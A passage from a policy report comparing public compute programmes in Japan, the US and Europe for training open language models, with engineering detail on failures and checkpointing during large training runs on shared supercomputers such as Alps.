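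Companies and universities could apply if they had a research base in Japan. NEDO covers half of a large company's eligible costs and two-thirds of a smaller company's. It pays the full cost of a winner's joint research with a university. Projects normally last six months, or up to a year if the developer both trains a model from scratch and tests it with users.

Applicants to this program must arrange their own chips, whereas an award from EuroHPC or ABCI includes access to a supercomputer. On the application form, they state which cloud provider they expect to use and, if it charges in foreign currency, what exchange rate their budget assumes. Reviewers check that they have already made progress in arranging the chips.

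METI and NEDO review GENIAC proposals one after the other. They look at how new the idea is, whether the performance targets are ambitious for the money requested, and whether the team has experience with large numbers of GPUs. They also judge the expected market and give extra credit for trials with user companies, especially abroad. Every applicant needs a concrete plan for turning the results into a business. A university consortium that only wants to publish a model could struggle to meet that requirement, although LLM-jp received GENIAC support in 2024.

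The January call had a budget of about 10 billion yen, which NEDO has to divide among all the winners. In his 2026 slides, Kurohashi calculated that 400 nodes for an AI service for Japanese researchers and students would cost 14 billion yen a year from commercial clouds. With eight chips per node, that is about 500 yen per GPU-hour. At this price, the call's entire budget would pay for roughly 20 million GPU-hours, about twice OpenEuroLLM's largest award, if none of it went on data or other costs.

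Kurohashi also estimated that the same 400 nodes would cost 10.5 billion yen a year, a quarter less than renting them, if the public sector bought and ran them for five years. He argued that this would also help universities keep their skills in running such machines. The estimate comes from an institute that is discussing such a purchase with mdx, and it depends on researchers using the machine heavily for all five years. Renting makes more sense for a single six-month training run, or when the government wants to start before a new supercomputer can be built. It therefore suits GENIAC's short projects, while a permanent service for researchers probably justifies a public machine.

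GENIAC no longer considers whether applicants plan to release their models. Under the rules of the 2025 call, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025), reviewers considered how far applicants would open up their models and code, and how much they disclosed about their datasets, though NEDO did not require publication. In the 2026 call, on openness, reviewers look only at plans to publish know-how and the results of user trials. Winners must now share their know-how where they can, in blog posts or talks, but they don't have to release datasets, source code or models.

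Winners must also protect their most important unpublished technology, including by limiting which employees can see it and getting confidentiality pledges from those who leave. These rules don't stop anyone from releasing a model, and a team that publishes everything has little left to protect. But they make secrecy look like the normal choice to a company that hasn't decided whether to release its model.

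Funding has also moved towards robots. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）（補助）【GX】」の公募要領* (2026), issued in May, offers 24 billion yen for models that control robots, more than twice the budget of the January call. It excludes projects that develop only a language model. It also lets winners build their own GPU clusters if they show that this is better value than renting and agree to publish how they did it.

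### LLM-jp's route through the programmes

LLM-jp began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 language researchers. It has since trained models on two public machines and two commercial clouds:

| Period | Model | Where it ran | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 billion parameters | mdx | University platform |
| From November 2023 | 175 billion (trial) | ABCI | AIST programme for building language models |
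| From April 2024 | 172 billion, first 0.4 trillion tokens | Google Cloud | GENIAC |
| Until December 2024 | 172 billion, up to 2.1 trillion tokens | SAKURA Internet, a Japanese cloud company | MEXT grant |
| 2025–2026 | LLM-jp-4, several sizes | ABCI 3.0 | Development acceleration use and MEXT funding |

Training the 172-billion-parameter model took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly a third of the compute used for Apertus. GENIAC paid for only about the first fifth of the training tokens. The project relied on public support, but it did most of this training run, its largest, on rented commercial chips. NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters* describes the model as the largest in the world at the time with public training data.

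The run also went wrong at first. Oda traces the problem to a single number in the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training. LLM-jp had used 0.00001, the value in Meta's report on Llama 2, when it should have used 0.00000001. In a comparison, models trained about three times faster with the correct value. The team lost a great deal of computing time and had to stop, investigate and retrain several models. It published its findings and learned that other Japanese developers had run into the same problem. Sharing a failure like this can save other groups a lot of machine time, and GENIAC now asks its winners to publish this kind of know-how.

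For LLM-jp-4, the project returned to a public machine. Kurohashi's 2025 slides list 191 ABCI nodes, a quarter of the system, as the project's main computing resource that year. On 3 April 2026, NII released a model with 8.6 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. Both trained on about 11.7 trillion tokens, according to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs*. Training compute comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the first and 2.7 × 10^23 for the second. Together they used less than half the compute of the 172-billion-parameter model. Even so, NII reports that they outperform GPT-4o on a Japanese conversation test, while the older model was at the level of GPT-3.5.

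LLM-jp-4 counts as fully open because NII published its weights, training corpus and development recipe. The weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. NII describes the release in its public ABCI report, *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築およびチューニング並びに透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*.

A much larger version was still in training in spring 2026. In November 2025, Kurohashi planned a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, to be trained on 64 ABCI nodes for six months from about January. The design had grown by April. NII's announcement that month gives 332 billion parameters with 31 billion active, while Kurohashi's slides from later in the month give 305 billion with 29 billion active and show that training had begun. NII plans to release the model by the end of March 2027.

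At the speed the original plan implied, training the larger design on 64 nodes would take eight to ten months, plus an interruption before ABCI's fiscal 2026 service opened on 30 April (ABCI, 2026). On those assumptions, training would have continued into autumn 2026 or later, with fine-tuning still to come. In August 2026, the tuned and pre-trained language models on LLM-jp's *リリース* page went up to 33 billion parameters, and the large model wasn't among them. A release in early 2027 therefore looks plausible, but a team that wanted to finish sooner would need more nodes.

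### Who publishes, and who has to

ABCI requires little of the projects it supports, as NICT's largest model shows. In fiscal 2025, NICT used the same discounted programme as LLM-jp to train a Japanese model with 208 billion parameters from scratch. Its one-page public report, *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, summarises the model and the 12 terabytes of Japanese text prepared for it, but does not mention a release. The project also produced smaller models with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters in collaboration with the company Preferred Networks, and anyone can download those.

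The Swallow models are more open than NICT's unreleased model but less open than LLM-jp. The Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST make them by further training existing open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, on Japanese text. This takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. ABCI is among the machines they have used. The weights are public, but a Swallow model based on Llama can't be fully open because Meta hasn't published Llama's training data.

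LLM-jp, NICT and the Swallow team have all used ABCI but made very different choices about what to release. LLM-jp publishes everything, including its discussions and failures, because that was its founding policy. If it changed that policy, neither ABCI's discount nor GENIAC's current rules would prevent it from withholding its next model. Europe's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, by contrast, made publishing the weights and architecture a condition of winning.

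GENIAC has a reasonable case for not requiring winners to release their models. They pay between a third and a half of the eligible costs, and the programme is meant to create competitive businesses. Some companies would probably stay away if they had to give their models to competitors. The case is weaker for ABCI's discounted time, because eligible users are public or non-profit bodies, or are already spending public research money. AIST could ask them to publish the weights, or explain why they can't, without losing many of the projects it wants to support.

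## How do US programmes support open model training?

The US government gets computing power to AI developers outside the big companies in three main ways. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with machine time from government centres and companies. The Department of Energy awards much larger amounts of time on its own supercomputers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, has also helped pay for a private cluster on which one non-profit, Ai2, builds fully open models.

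### NAIRR

NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. Government centres and companies offer machine time, cloud credits or access to their models, and researchers apply through one website. Demand exceeded supply from the start. Reviewers approved about 50 projects, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, but the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced awards for only 35.

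*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of request. Most research projects use the standard one. Teachers can apply for classroom resources. Newcomers can ask for a start-up award, which takes about two weeks to review and gives them up to three months on a single machine. A "deep partnership" pairs a project with a company that wants to work on it closely.

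For a standard request, applicants can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time of year, and at least two reviewers read it. They judge whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, can start soon, is technically feasible and needs NAIRR's resources. They also consider the team's experience and how well it justifies the hours it requests. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines, and may change the machine or the amount requested. Applicants get a decision within three months and access one to three weeks later, and must use their time within 12 months.

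NAIRR, unlike ABCI and GENIAC, requires its users to make their research products openly available. Dahan and colleagues don't specify whether this rule covers a model's weights and training data, but creating open-source models is one of NAIRR's focus areas, so the programme suits groups that want to publish everything.

NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests, but the size of the available machines limits how much computing time a group can get. On the January 2026 list, the government-funded machine with the most H100-class chips is Vista in Texas, which has 608 chips of the same family as those in Alps. The main Apertus run took 6 million GPU-hours, which would occupy all of Vista for about 411 days, longer than NAIRR gives any project. The list has a total of 1,360 H100-class chips, but they are spread over five machines in five states.

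Companies provide similar amounts of computing time. NVIDIA gave each of its NAIRR groups at least four eight-GPU servers for at least a month, or a minimum of about 23,000 GPU-hours. The developers of Hubble, a set of language models for studying how models memorise their training text, received much more. They used 200,000 GPU-hours on 64 A100 chips in NVIDIA's cloud, according to *Hubble* (2025).

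Hubble's award comes to about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming the 30% utilisation that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend for language models. That is roughly 1% of the compute needed to train Apertus 70B. Meta's Llama 2 70B, an older model trained on only 2 trillion tokens, took about twelve times as much compute as Hubble's award provided.

A company's whole contribution can be less than one large training run needs. Voltage Park promised a million H100-hours for all of its NAIRR projects together (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025), a sixth of the GPU-hours in the main Apertus run. Contributions can also stop. By January 2026, the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds were all "on pause", so a group hoping to follow Hubble's route would have needed another provider.

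*The NAIRR Pilot*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimates that the computing time NAIRR had given to projects by mid-2024 came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP if every chip ran at its theoretical peak. That is about half of the compute used to train Apertus 70B. At 30% utilisation, all the first NAIRR projects together had about 15% of the compute used for Apertus 70B. Most of the capacity came from Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that was due to close in October 2024.

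### A permanent NAIRR

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept the pilot going and announced a permanent operations centre in September 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on a budget of $35 million over five years. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot had by then served about 900 research teams and educators.

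The centre will run a single application website, support and train users, and coordinate the agencies and companies that provide resources. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars it from buying or running the research computers and from holding competitions to choose which resources join. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years. The centre may well make NAIRR easier to use, but training a large model through it will still depend on what NSF's other programmes and the companies provide.

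### INCITE and ALCC

The Department of Energy has two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Its INCITE programme awards about 60% of the time on them. A second programme, ALCC, awards 10% to 30% to projects closer to the department's mission, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

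INCITE takes applications once a year from researchers and companies anywhere in the world. Over four months, international panels judge the science while staff at the two laboratories check whether each project is technically ready, and a committee then makes the final choice. For 2026 it chose just over half of the proposals, 75 of 143 (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2026), but applicants had to write up to 15 pages each and show how their software performed at scale.

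INCITE awards are far larger than NAIRR's. INCITE expects most awards for 2027 to fall between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. Each Aurora node has six Intel GPUs, each with a peak of 458 teraFLOP per second, according to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained there. An award of 2 million node-hours on Aurora therefore provides 12 million GPU-hours, on chips with a little under half the peak speed of those in Alps. At 30% utilisation, a run the size of Apertus 70B would take about 2.1 million node-hours, just above the normal range.

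INCITE's rules also suit large training runs. Projects should normally use around 20% or more of some part of the machine, such as its processors, memory or network, and INCITE may turn down requests that are much smaller than the average award. A university group that only wants to adapt an existing model might therefore request too little computing time to qualify.

ALCC accepts plans of up to three years, but projects must renew each year. It also takes back part of any unused time on fixed dates (1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027 in the current round). Like LUMI's cut-off policy, this is awkward for teams that start slowly.

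The project that has gained most from INCITE's approach is AuroraGPT, Argonne's attempt to build foundation models for science. In 2025 it received 770,000 node-hours on Aurora, according to Argonne National Laboratory. For 2026 INCITE (2026) gave it 3 million, or 18 million GPU-hours, about 3% of Aurora's capacity for the year. At 30% utilisation, this allows about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP:

3 million × 3,600 × 6 × 458 trillion × 0.3 = 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP

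So AuroraGPT has enough computing time to train a model like Apertus 70B, with some left for experiments. It also plans models with 400 billion parameters or more. If such a model used all its parameters for every token, the whole award would cover less than 4 trillion tokens, about a quarter of what Apertus trained on. With a mixture-of-experts design, the same award would cover many more tokens. The project's summary for 2026 describes planned models but mentions no finished ones.

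### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. It hasn't visibly changed INCITE's terms. The call for 2027, which opened in April 2026, offers up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora, the same share as the year before. The Department of Energy announced larger machines in October 2025, including Discovery at Oak Ridge and Solstice at Argonne, but the 2027 call doesn't cover them.

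The mission's larger effect may come from new funding for particular goals. Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, reports that the Department of War expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027 to science and technology challenges. Part of this is for a biosecurity computing project with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Such spending could produce a lot of scientific AI without giving outside groups any more computing time to train open models.

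### What have groups trained on these machines?

US public machines have supported open model training, but the language models trained from scratch on them are small, at least those for which figures are known. The clearest case is RedPajama-INCITE, a family of general language models from 2023 with up to 7 billion parameters. The developers trained them on Summit with an INCITE award, which *RedPajama* (2024) acknowledges, and published both the data and the weights. Also in 2023, an Oak Ridge team used Frontier to train FORGE, a set of open models for science. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), which cites FORGE, studied how to train much larger models on the same machine.

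The most recent example comes from Intel, which made Aurora's chips. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained two small Mula models on 4 trillion tokens each. They also trained three larger ones, with up to 220 billion parameters, on only 100 billion tokens each, because they mainly wanted to show that their software worked at that size. When they scaled training of the largest model from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (half-GPUs), they kept about 90% of the efficiency. This is good evidence that Aurora can handle a large run, but the largest model was trained on too few tokens to be of much use to anyone else.

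The table compares the largest fully trained model in each family with two European ones. The compute figures come from the usual formula.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE (2023) | Summit | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| FORGE (2023) | Frontier | 26 billion | up to 257 billion | at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Mula-7B (2026) | Aurora | 7 billion, 1.3 billion active | 4 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
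| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

BLOOM used over nine times as much compute as any of the American models, and Apertus about 150 times as much. A likely reason is that the US laboratories have given most of their computing time to other work. The 2026 INCITE awards went largely to simulations of subjects such as fusion plasmas, exploding stars and proteins, and many of the AI projects among them build specialised scientific models. Machine size doesn't explain the gap, since Frontier and Aurora are both much larger than Jean Zay was in 2022.

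Some language models that receive computing time may never be made public. A team from the Department of Energy and the Department of Veterans Affairs used INCITE time to train two models from scratch on the health records of millions of veterans. The larger model has 13.6 billion parameters, and the team now has 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora for a model with 100 billion. Because models can memorise parts of their training data, publishing the weights could expose patients' records.

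Other projects start from a company's open-weight model, which takes far less computing. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes further training of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on astronomy texts, using 184 Frontier nodes. Another Oak Ridge group has 750,000 node-hours to adapt the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick to reason about genes and proteins. The group plans to open the adapted model for scientific use, but that model, like the Llama-based Swallow models, can't be fully open.

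NAIRR has also supported open scientific models that don't primarily work with text. Walrus predicts how fluids behave, and its developers have published the data, code and weights. MIST is a family of models that work with molecules. According to NVIDIA, its developers used 40 GPUs from a NAIRR award and 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine. These projects fit easily within the available awards, which is probably one reason NAIRR has produced more results with them than with general language models.

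### Paying Ai2 directly

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, develops the fully open Olmo language models. In 2025 it won $152 million for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). NVIDIA provides $77 million of this, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) provides the remaining $75 million or so.

OMAI's cluster came online in May 2026. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), it uses NVIDIA B300 systems, and the company Cirrascale Cloud Services deploys and manages it with Ai2. Ai2's announcement does not give the number of chips. No public or university centre runs the cluster, so it is a publicly subsidised private cluster. Four universities are partners in the project, but the announcement describes no way for other groups to apply for time. Outside researchers benefit mainly from the models, data and code that Ai2 publishes.

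Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists many releases under the project, including the Olmo 3 language models (November 2025) and Molmo 2 (December 2025), which works with images and video. Both came out before the cluster started running, so Ai2 must have trained them on other machines. They show what Ai2 can do with the funding, but the cluster was too new in 2026 to judge.

Ai2, which runs one of the best-known American open model projects, got its early public supercomputer time in Europe. For the first OLMo model in 2024, it trained one version on LUMI in Finland, which has AMD chips, and another on NVIDIA chips from a commercial provider, partly to check that its software worked equally well on both. Frontier, a US public supercomputer with the same AMD chips as LUMI, was already running at the time.

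A developer with its own cluster can run experiments without applying for each one. The final training run is often a small part of the work, and Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of the computing in a training effort goes on exploration. At that ratio, a project with a final run of 6 million GPU-hours would need about 33 million in total. The Swiss project seems to have managed with roughly a third of that total. But a team that receives only enough time for its final run must make many design decisions without testing them.

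The drawback of OMAI is that one team decides how to use a lot of NSF money. If Ai2 chooses a poor design or neglects a language that matters to other researchers, those researchers can't use the cluster to try something else. Ai2's record of publishing data, code and intermediate model versions reduces this risk, because other groups can at least start from its work.

### State clusters

Some states are also planning or building shared machines. New York and a group of universities founded Empire AI in 2024, and its first system began operating at the University at Buffalo that year. California is at an earlier stage. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, provides for a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute but doesn't fund the machine. A report is due to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

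NSF now wants to add federal money to state projects like these. Applications for its first State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs were due on 4 November 2026, with about ten awards planned in each round. NVIDIA has joined the programme and presents Florida, where public universities share AI computing, as a model for it. NJIT's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* gives a funding range of $40 million to $100 million but does not specify whether this is per hub or for all hubs combined. If it is per hub, a single hub could afford a cluster large enough for serious language-model training. However, the programme's main aims are scientific discovery and education, and a hub that serves every university in a state may find it hard to reserve most of its chips for one project.

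### Many small awards or a few large ones?

NAIRR gives modest amounts of computing time to hundreds of groups, while INCITE makes a few dozen very large awards. The case for small awards is that a lot of good AI research doesn't need much computing. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a NAIRR project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The project found a new kind of security risk without needing to train a foundation model.

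In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 improvements in training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A small NAIRR award provides enough compute for that.

But Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations was doubling every year. His data cover methods, so they don't measure the value of a finished model that other people can use. Neither a small award nor a hundred small awards on different machines can produce a model like Apertus. Many small projects also depend on an existing open model. For example, researchers who study the internals of language models need access to the weights.

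Small awards therefore seem the better default for AI research in general, with a few very large ones for models that many other groups will use. The US already makes both kinds, but it doesn't require openness for the large ones. NAIRR requires open results but has too little computing time for a large model. INCITE has enough time, but in its instructions it doesn't ask applicants for a plan to release a model's weights, and it lists scientific impact as the main basis for awards. A requirement to publish the weights of general-purpose models, with exceptions for cases like the veterans' records, would place little burden on INCITE and would make its largest AI awards useful to many more people.

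## What happens when a large training run is put on a shared scientific machine?

A group that wins several million GPU-hours still has to get its training run to work on a machine that the centre set up mainly for other research. Users submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that holds each job in a queue until enough nodes are free and stops it when its time limit runs out. This works well for thousands of separate simulations that take a few hours each, but badly for training a large model, which is a single calculation that lasts for months.

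Martins said that EuroLLM's developers sometimes faced long queues on MareNostrum 5, and that short time limits forced them to restart training often. Each restart takes time because all the chips have to reload the model before they do any new work.

Some AI research fits the usual arrangement much better. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), researchers trained many smaller models side by side on LUMI, at one point using about 2,200 nodes, or 86% of its GPUs. No model needed more than 64 nodes, so a broken node stopped only one run.

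In a large run, all the chips work on one model and exchange results at every step. The slowest chip sets the pace, and a crash on one node usually stops the whole job, so very rare faults become routine. Coles and colleagues describe a bug in which two programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port. The chance was about 0.6% at small scale. If that is the chance for one node, the chance of at least one collision among 256 nodes is

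1 − 0.994^256 ≈ 0.79

which is close to the 78% they report. A developer testing on a single node would hardly ever see this bug.

### How thousands of chips share one model

Apertus 70B doesn't fit on one chip. Its parameters take up 140 GB at two bytes each, while a GH200 chip like those in JUPITER has 96 GB of GPU memory. Training also requires memory for the values the optimiser stores, which need far more space than the parameters. The smallest setup on Alps with enough memory to train the model had 32 chips.

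Developers divide the work in three ways. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer between several chips, which must exchange results many times in every training step. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers and passes the data from one group to the next. Data parallelism trains several copies of the model, each split up in these ways, on different text and combines their results after every step.

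Most large runs combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, and the number of processors is the product of the three. Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024) report in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* that they trained Poro, a Finnish and English model, on LUMI with 2-way tensor, 4-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 1,024 processors.

Apertus used 4-way tensor parallelism because each Alps node has four chips. Two chips in the same node can exchange 1,200 gigabits per second, six times what each chip can send over the network between nodes, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026). Tensor parallelism requires more communication than the other forms of parallelism, so it makes sense to keep it inside a node.

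### Preparing Alps for Apertus

CSCS uses software to divide Alps into separate platforms, such as one for weather and climate work. It gave AI training a platform of about 1,500 nodes and could move more nodes there when a deadline approached. Preparation began in 2024, and the main training ran from March to early August 2025.

The first problems came before any training. To respect websites' opt-outs, users at CSCS downloaded up-to-date copies of the files that specify what crawlers may collect from each site. CSCS has a 400-gigabit internet connection, and the requests looked like an attack to outside internet providers. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, other scientists would have lost access to services they relied on.

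CSCS tightened its procedures, but a similar problem arose when the team collected images for Apertus 1.5. Some of the addresses it downloaded from were on security blacklists, and internet providers then blacklisted one of the centre's shared addresses. The team paused the downloads and built a better filter. EPFL reports that the filter rejected fewer than 0.01% of downloads in its first production run.

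Converting the training text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours of computing, but it put such a load on the shared storage that other users temporarily had trouble using the file system.

### What went wrong during training

The early large runs varied widely in speed and restarted often. Engineers compared the training logs with measurements from the rest of the system and found that much of the variation came from storage. Thousands of processes were reading small pieces of a 63-terabyte dataset from hard disks while unrelated jobs used the same disks. CSCS moved the dataset to flash storage, which handles many small reads better. It kept the checkpoints, periodic saves of the full training state, on hard disks because these handle large files well.

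Part of the variation came from an NVIDIA driver feature that automatically moved frequently used data into GPU memory. It interrupted some processor cores so often that training slowed unpredictably. CSCS switched the feature off until it could install a corrected driver.

The GH200 caused another problem because its CPU and GPU share access to memory. Linux stored copies of recently read files in GPU memory, and a bug prevented it from reliably clearing them, so training ran out of memory on seemingly random nodes. CSCS cleared these copies before each job and rejected any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory available. Memory could still fill up during a long job until a later driver fixed the bug.

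Other faults crashed the run. One was a timing error in Linux. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version validated for Alps still contained it, so engineers put a workaround into the NVIDIA driver. A second fault crashed jobs at random as they started, and was almost certain to crash large ones. The engineers first suspected the training code, but traced the crashes to an NVIDIA library that compiles code for the GPU. They packaged a newer version of the library with the training software.

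CSCS tested the communication patterns of AI training on more and more nodes to find the network faults. With its industry partners, it found that small control messages were getting stuck behind bulk data. Sending the control messages in a separate class of traffic fixed this, and the fix is now in the public version of the network software. The training program was also sending many small messages, each with its own delay, so the team combined them into fewer, larger ones.

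A storm interrupted training by disrupting the system that cools Alps with lake water, and other projects at the centre sometimes took priority over the run.

### How much time did the run lose?

After the fixes, runs on 2,048 chips kept a nearly constant speed. Coles and colleagues show this in graphs but don't give the average speed before and after. In their scaling test, with the same amount of text in each step, 4,096 chips reached about 80% of the efficiency of 32 chips, so 128 times as many chips trained the model about 102 times as fast.

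Based on the published figures, the run would take 59 days on 4,096 chips at the measured speed without interruption. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimated 90 days, which allows for losing about a third of that time.

According to the logs of Apertus 1.5, the main training of its 70-billion-parameter version took 734 hours of running time, split into 101 jobs that lasted about seven hours on average. EPFL estimates that startup, saving, loading and stalls before crashes made the effective speed roughly 30% lower than the speed during steady training. This estimate excludes any wait between jobs, which could be long on a shared machine. For about two weeks, another project needed all of Alps, so Apertus could train only on nights and weekends.

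Training runs on private machines lose time too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 6,144-GPU run that had to recover 103 times in 21.9 days, about once every five hours. The run spent 77% of its time on training steps that were kept. Alps did worse, but not dramatically worse for a machine with many other users.

### How often should a run save?

A run that saves too rarely repeats a lot of work after each crash, and one that saves too often spends its time saving. Let C be the time to save, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A crash comes on average halfway through an interval, so repeated work takes up about T/(2M). The total is smallest when these two shares are equal, which gives the Young–Daly formula:

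T ≈ √(2 × C × M)

The Apertus team used this formula but didn't publish exact values for C and M. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) gives a rate of 6.5 failures per thousand node-days for one of Meta's clusters. At that rate, 1,024 nodes would have 6.7 failures a day, or one every 3.6 hours, which fits the "few hours" that the Apertus team expected between failures.

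The table compares a save that stops training for five minutes with one that stops it for ten seconds, assuming that each restart takes five minutes.

| | 5-minute save | 10-second save |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between saves | 47 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Time spent saving | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Time spent repeating work | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Time spent restarting | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Total GPU-hours lost | about 24% | about 6% |

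Over a 90-day run on 4,096 chips, the faster save would avoid wasting about 1.5 million GPU-hours, more than BLOOM's whole training run used. Reliability also matters, since even the five-minute save would lose only about 14% on Meta's better cluster, with its 2.34 failures per thousand node-days.

Apertus saved every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale. Each save took a few seconds because the chips kept training while the system wrote the files in the background. For a ten-second save, 24 minutes is longer than the formula recommends, but it raises the total loss only from about 6% to 8.5%. Saving less often also reduces the load on the shared disks. A full checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 is about 1.2 terabytes, so saving one every 8.5 minutes would mean writing about 200 terabytes a day.

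Crashes at this rate would therefore explain only part of the loss the Apertus team expected, which was a third of the time. The rest presumably comes from slow starts, periods of reduced speed and faults that take more than five minutes to resolve.

### LUMI and its AMD chips

On LUMI, teams first had to adapt training programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. *FinGPT* (2023), which introduced an earlier family of Finnish models, converted the program used to train BLOOM and ran it on up to 192 LUMI nodes. Poro's developers then used the converted program.

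This knowledge still seems to pass from person to person. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, thanks Risto Luukkonen, who led the Poro paper, for sharing his experience and an AMD version of another training program. A group without such contacts might lose weeks of a short allocation.

Poro ran on 512 AMD chips at a combined 49,618 teraFLOP per second, about 25% of their peak. That figure apparently includes calculations the chips repeated to save memory. Applying the usual formula to the number of tokens per second gives about 18%, compared with 30% for Apertus. *Register Always Matters* (2025), a study of training data, trained models with under 2 billion parameters on 16 LUMI nodes, and its figures work out at about 15%.

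*Democratizing AI* (2025) lists three large tests in which the same AMD chips did better, reaching between 22% and 32% of peak, one of them on 32,768 half-chips. These were mostly demonstrations of speed, which don't have to run for months, but they suggest that Poro's low figure came more from its software and settings than from the hardware. The choice of chip also doesn't seem to affect model quality, since versions of *OLMo* (2024) trained on AMD and NVIDIA chips got nearly identical test results.

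### MareNostrum 5

MareNostrum 5 has NVIDIA H100 chips, so standard training software runs on it. However, each chip has 64 GB of memory instead of the usual 80 GB, and each node has four chips instead of eight, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Spanish-led family of models. Developers therefore have to split a model into smaller pieces and can't use as much tensor parallelism within a node. Salamandra's developers also copied training data into each node's own memory to speed up reading.

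Hardware faults in the communication between nodes delayed EuroLLM's largest jobs on this machine. Martins listed these faults among a few "hiccups" and didn't say how long the delays lasted. The team still finished its largest model, which has 22.6 billion parameters and trained on about 4 trillion tokens, according to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). That comes to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At Apertus's average speed per chip, the training would take about 520,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of EuroLLM's grant, which would leave the rest for delays and experiments.

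EuroLLM's report doesn't give the training speed. The best available figures for MareNostrum 5 come from *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025), a paper on adapting existing models to medicine.

| Run | Machine | Chips | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps | up to 4,096 | about 30% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, main training | Alps | 2,048 | 20–33% |
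| Poro 34B | LUMI | 512 | about 18% |
| *Register Always Matters* models | LUMI | 64 | about 15% |
| Aloe (adapting existing models) | MareNostrum 5 | up to about 100 | 41–54% |

Aloe's jobs on MareNostrum 5 used at most about 100 chips, so they avoided most of the communication that slows down a run on thousands. Its high figures therefore don't show that MareNostrum 5 is the best machine for a large run.

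### Interference from other users

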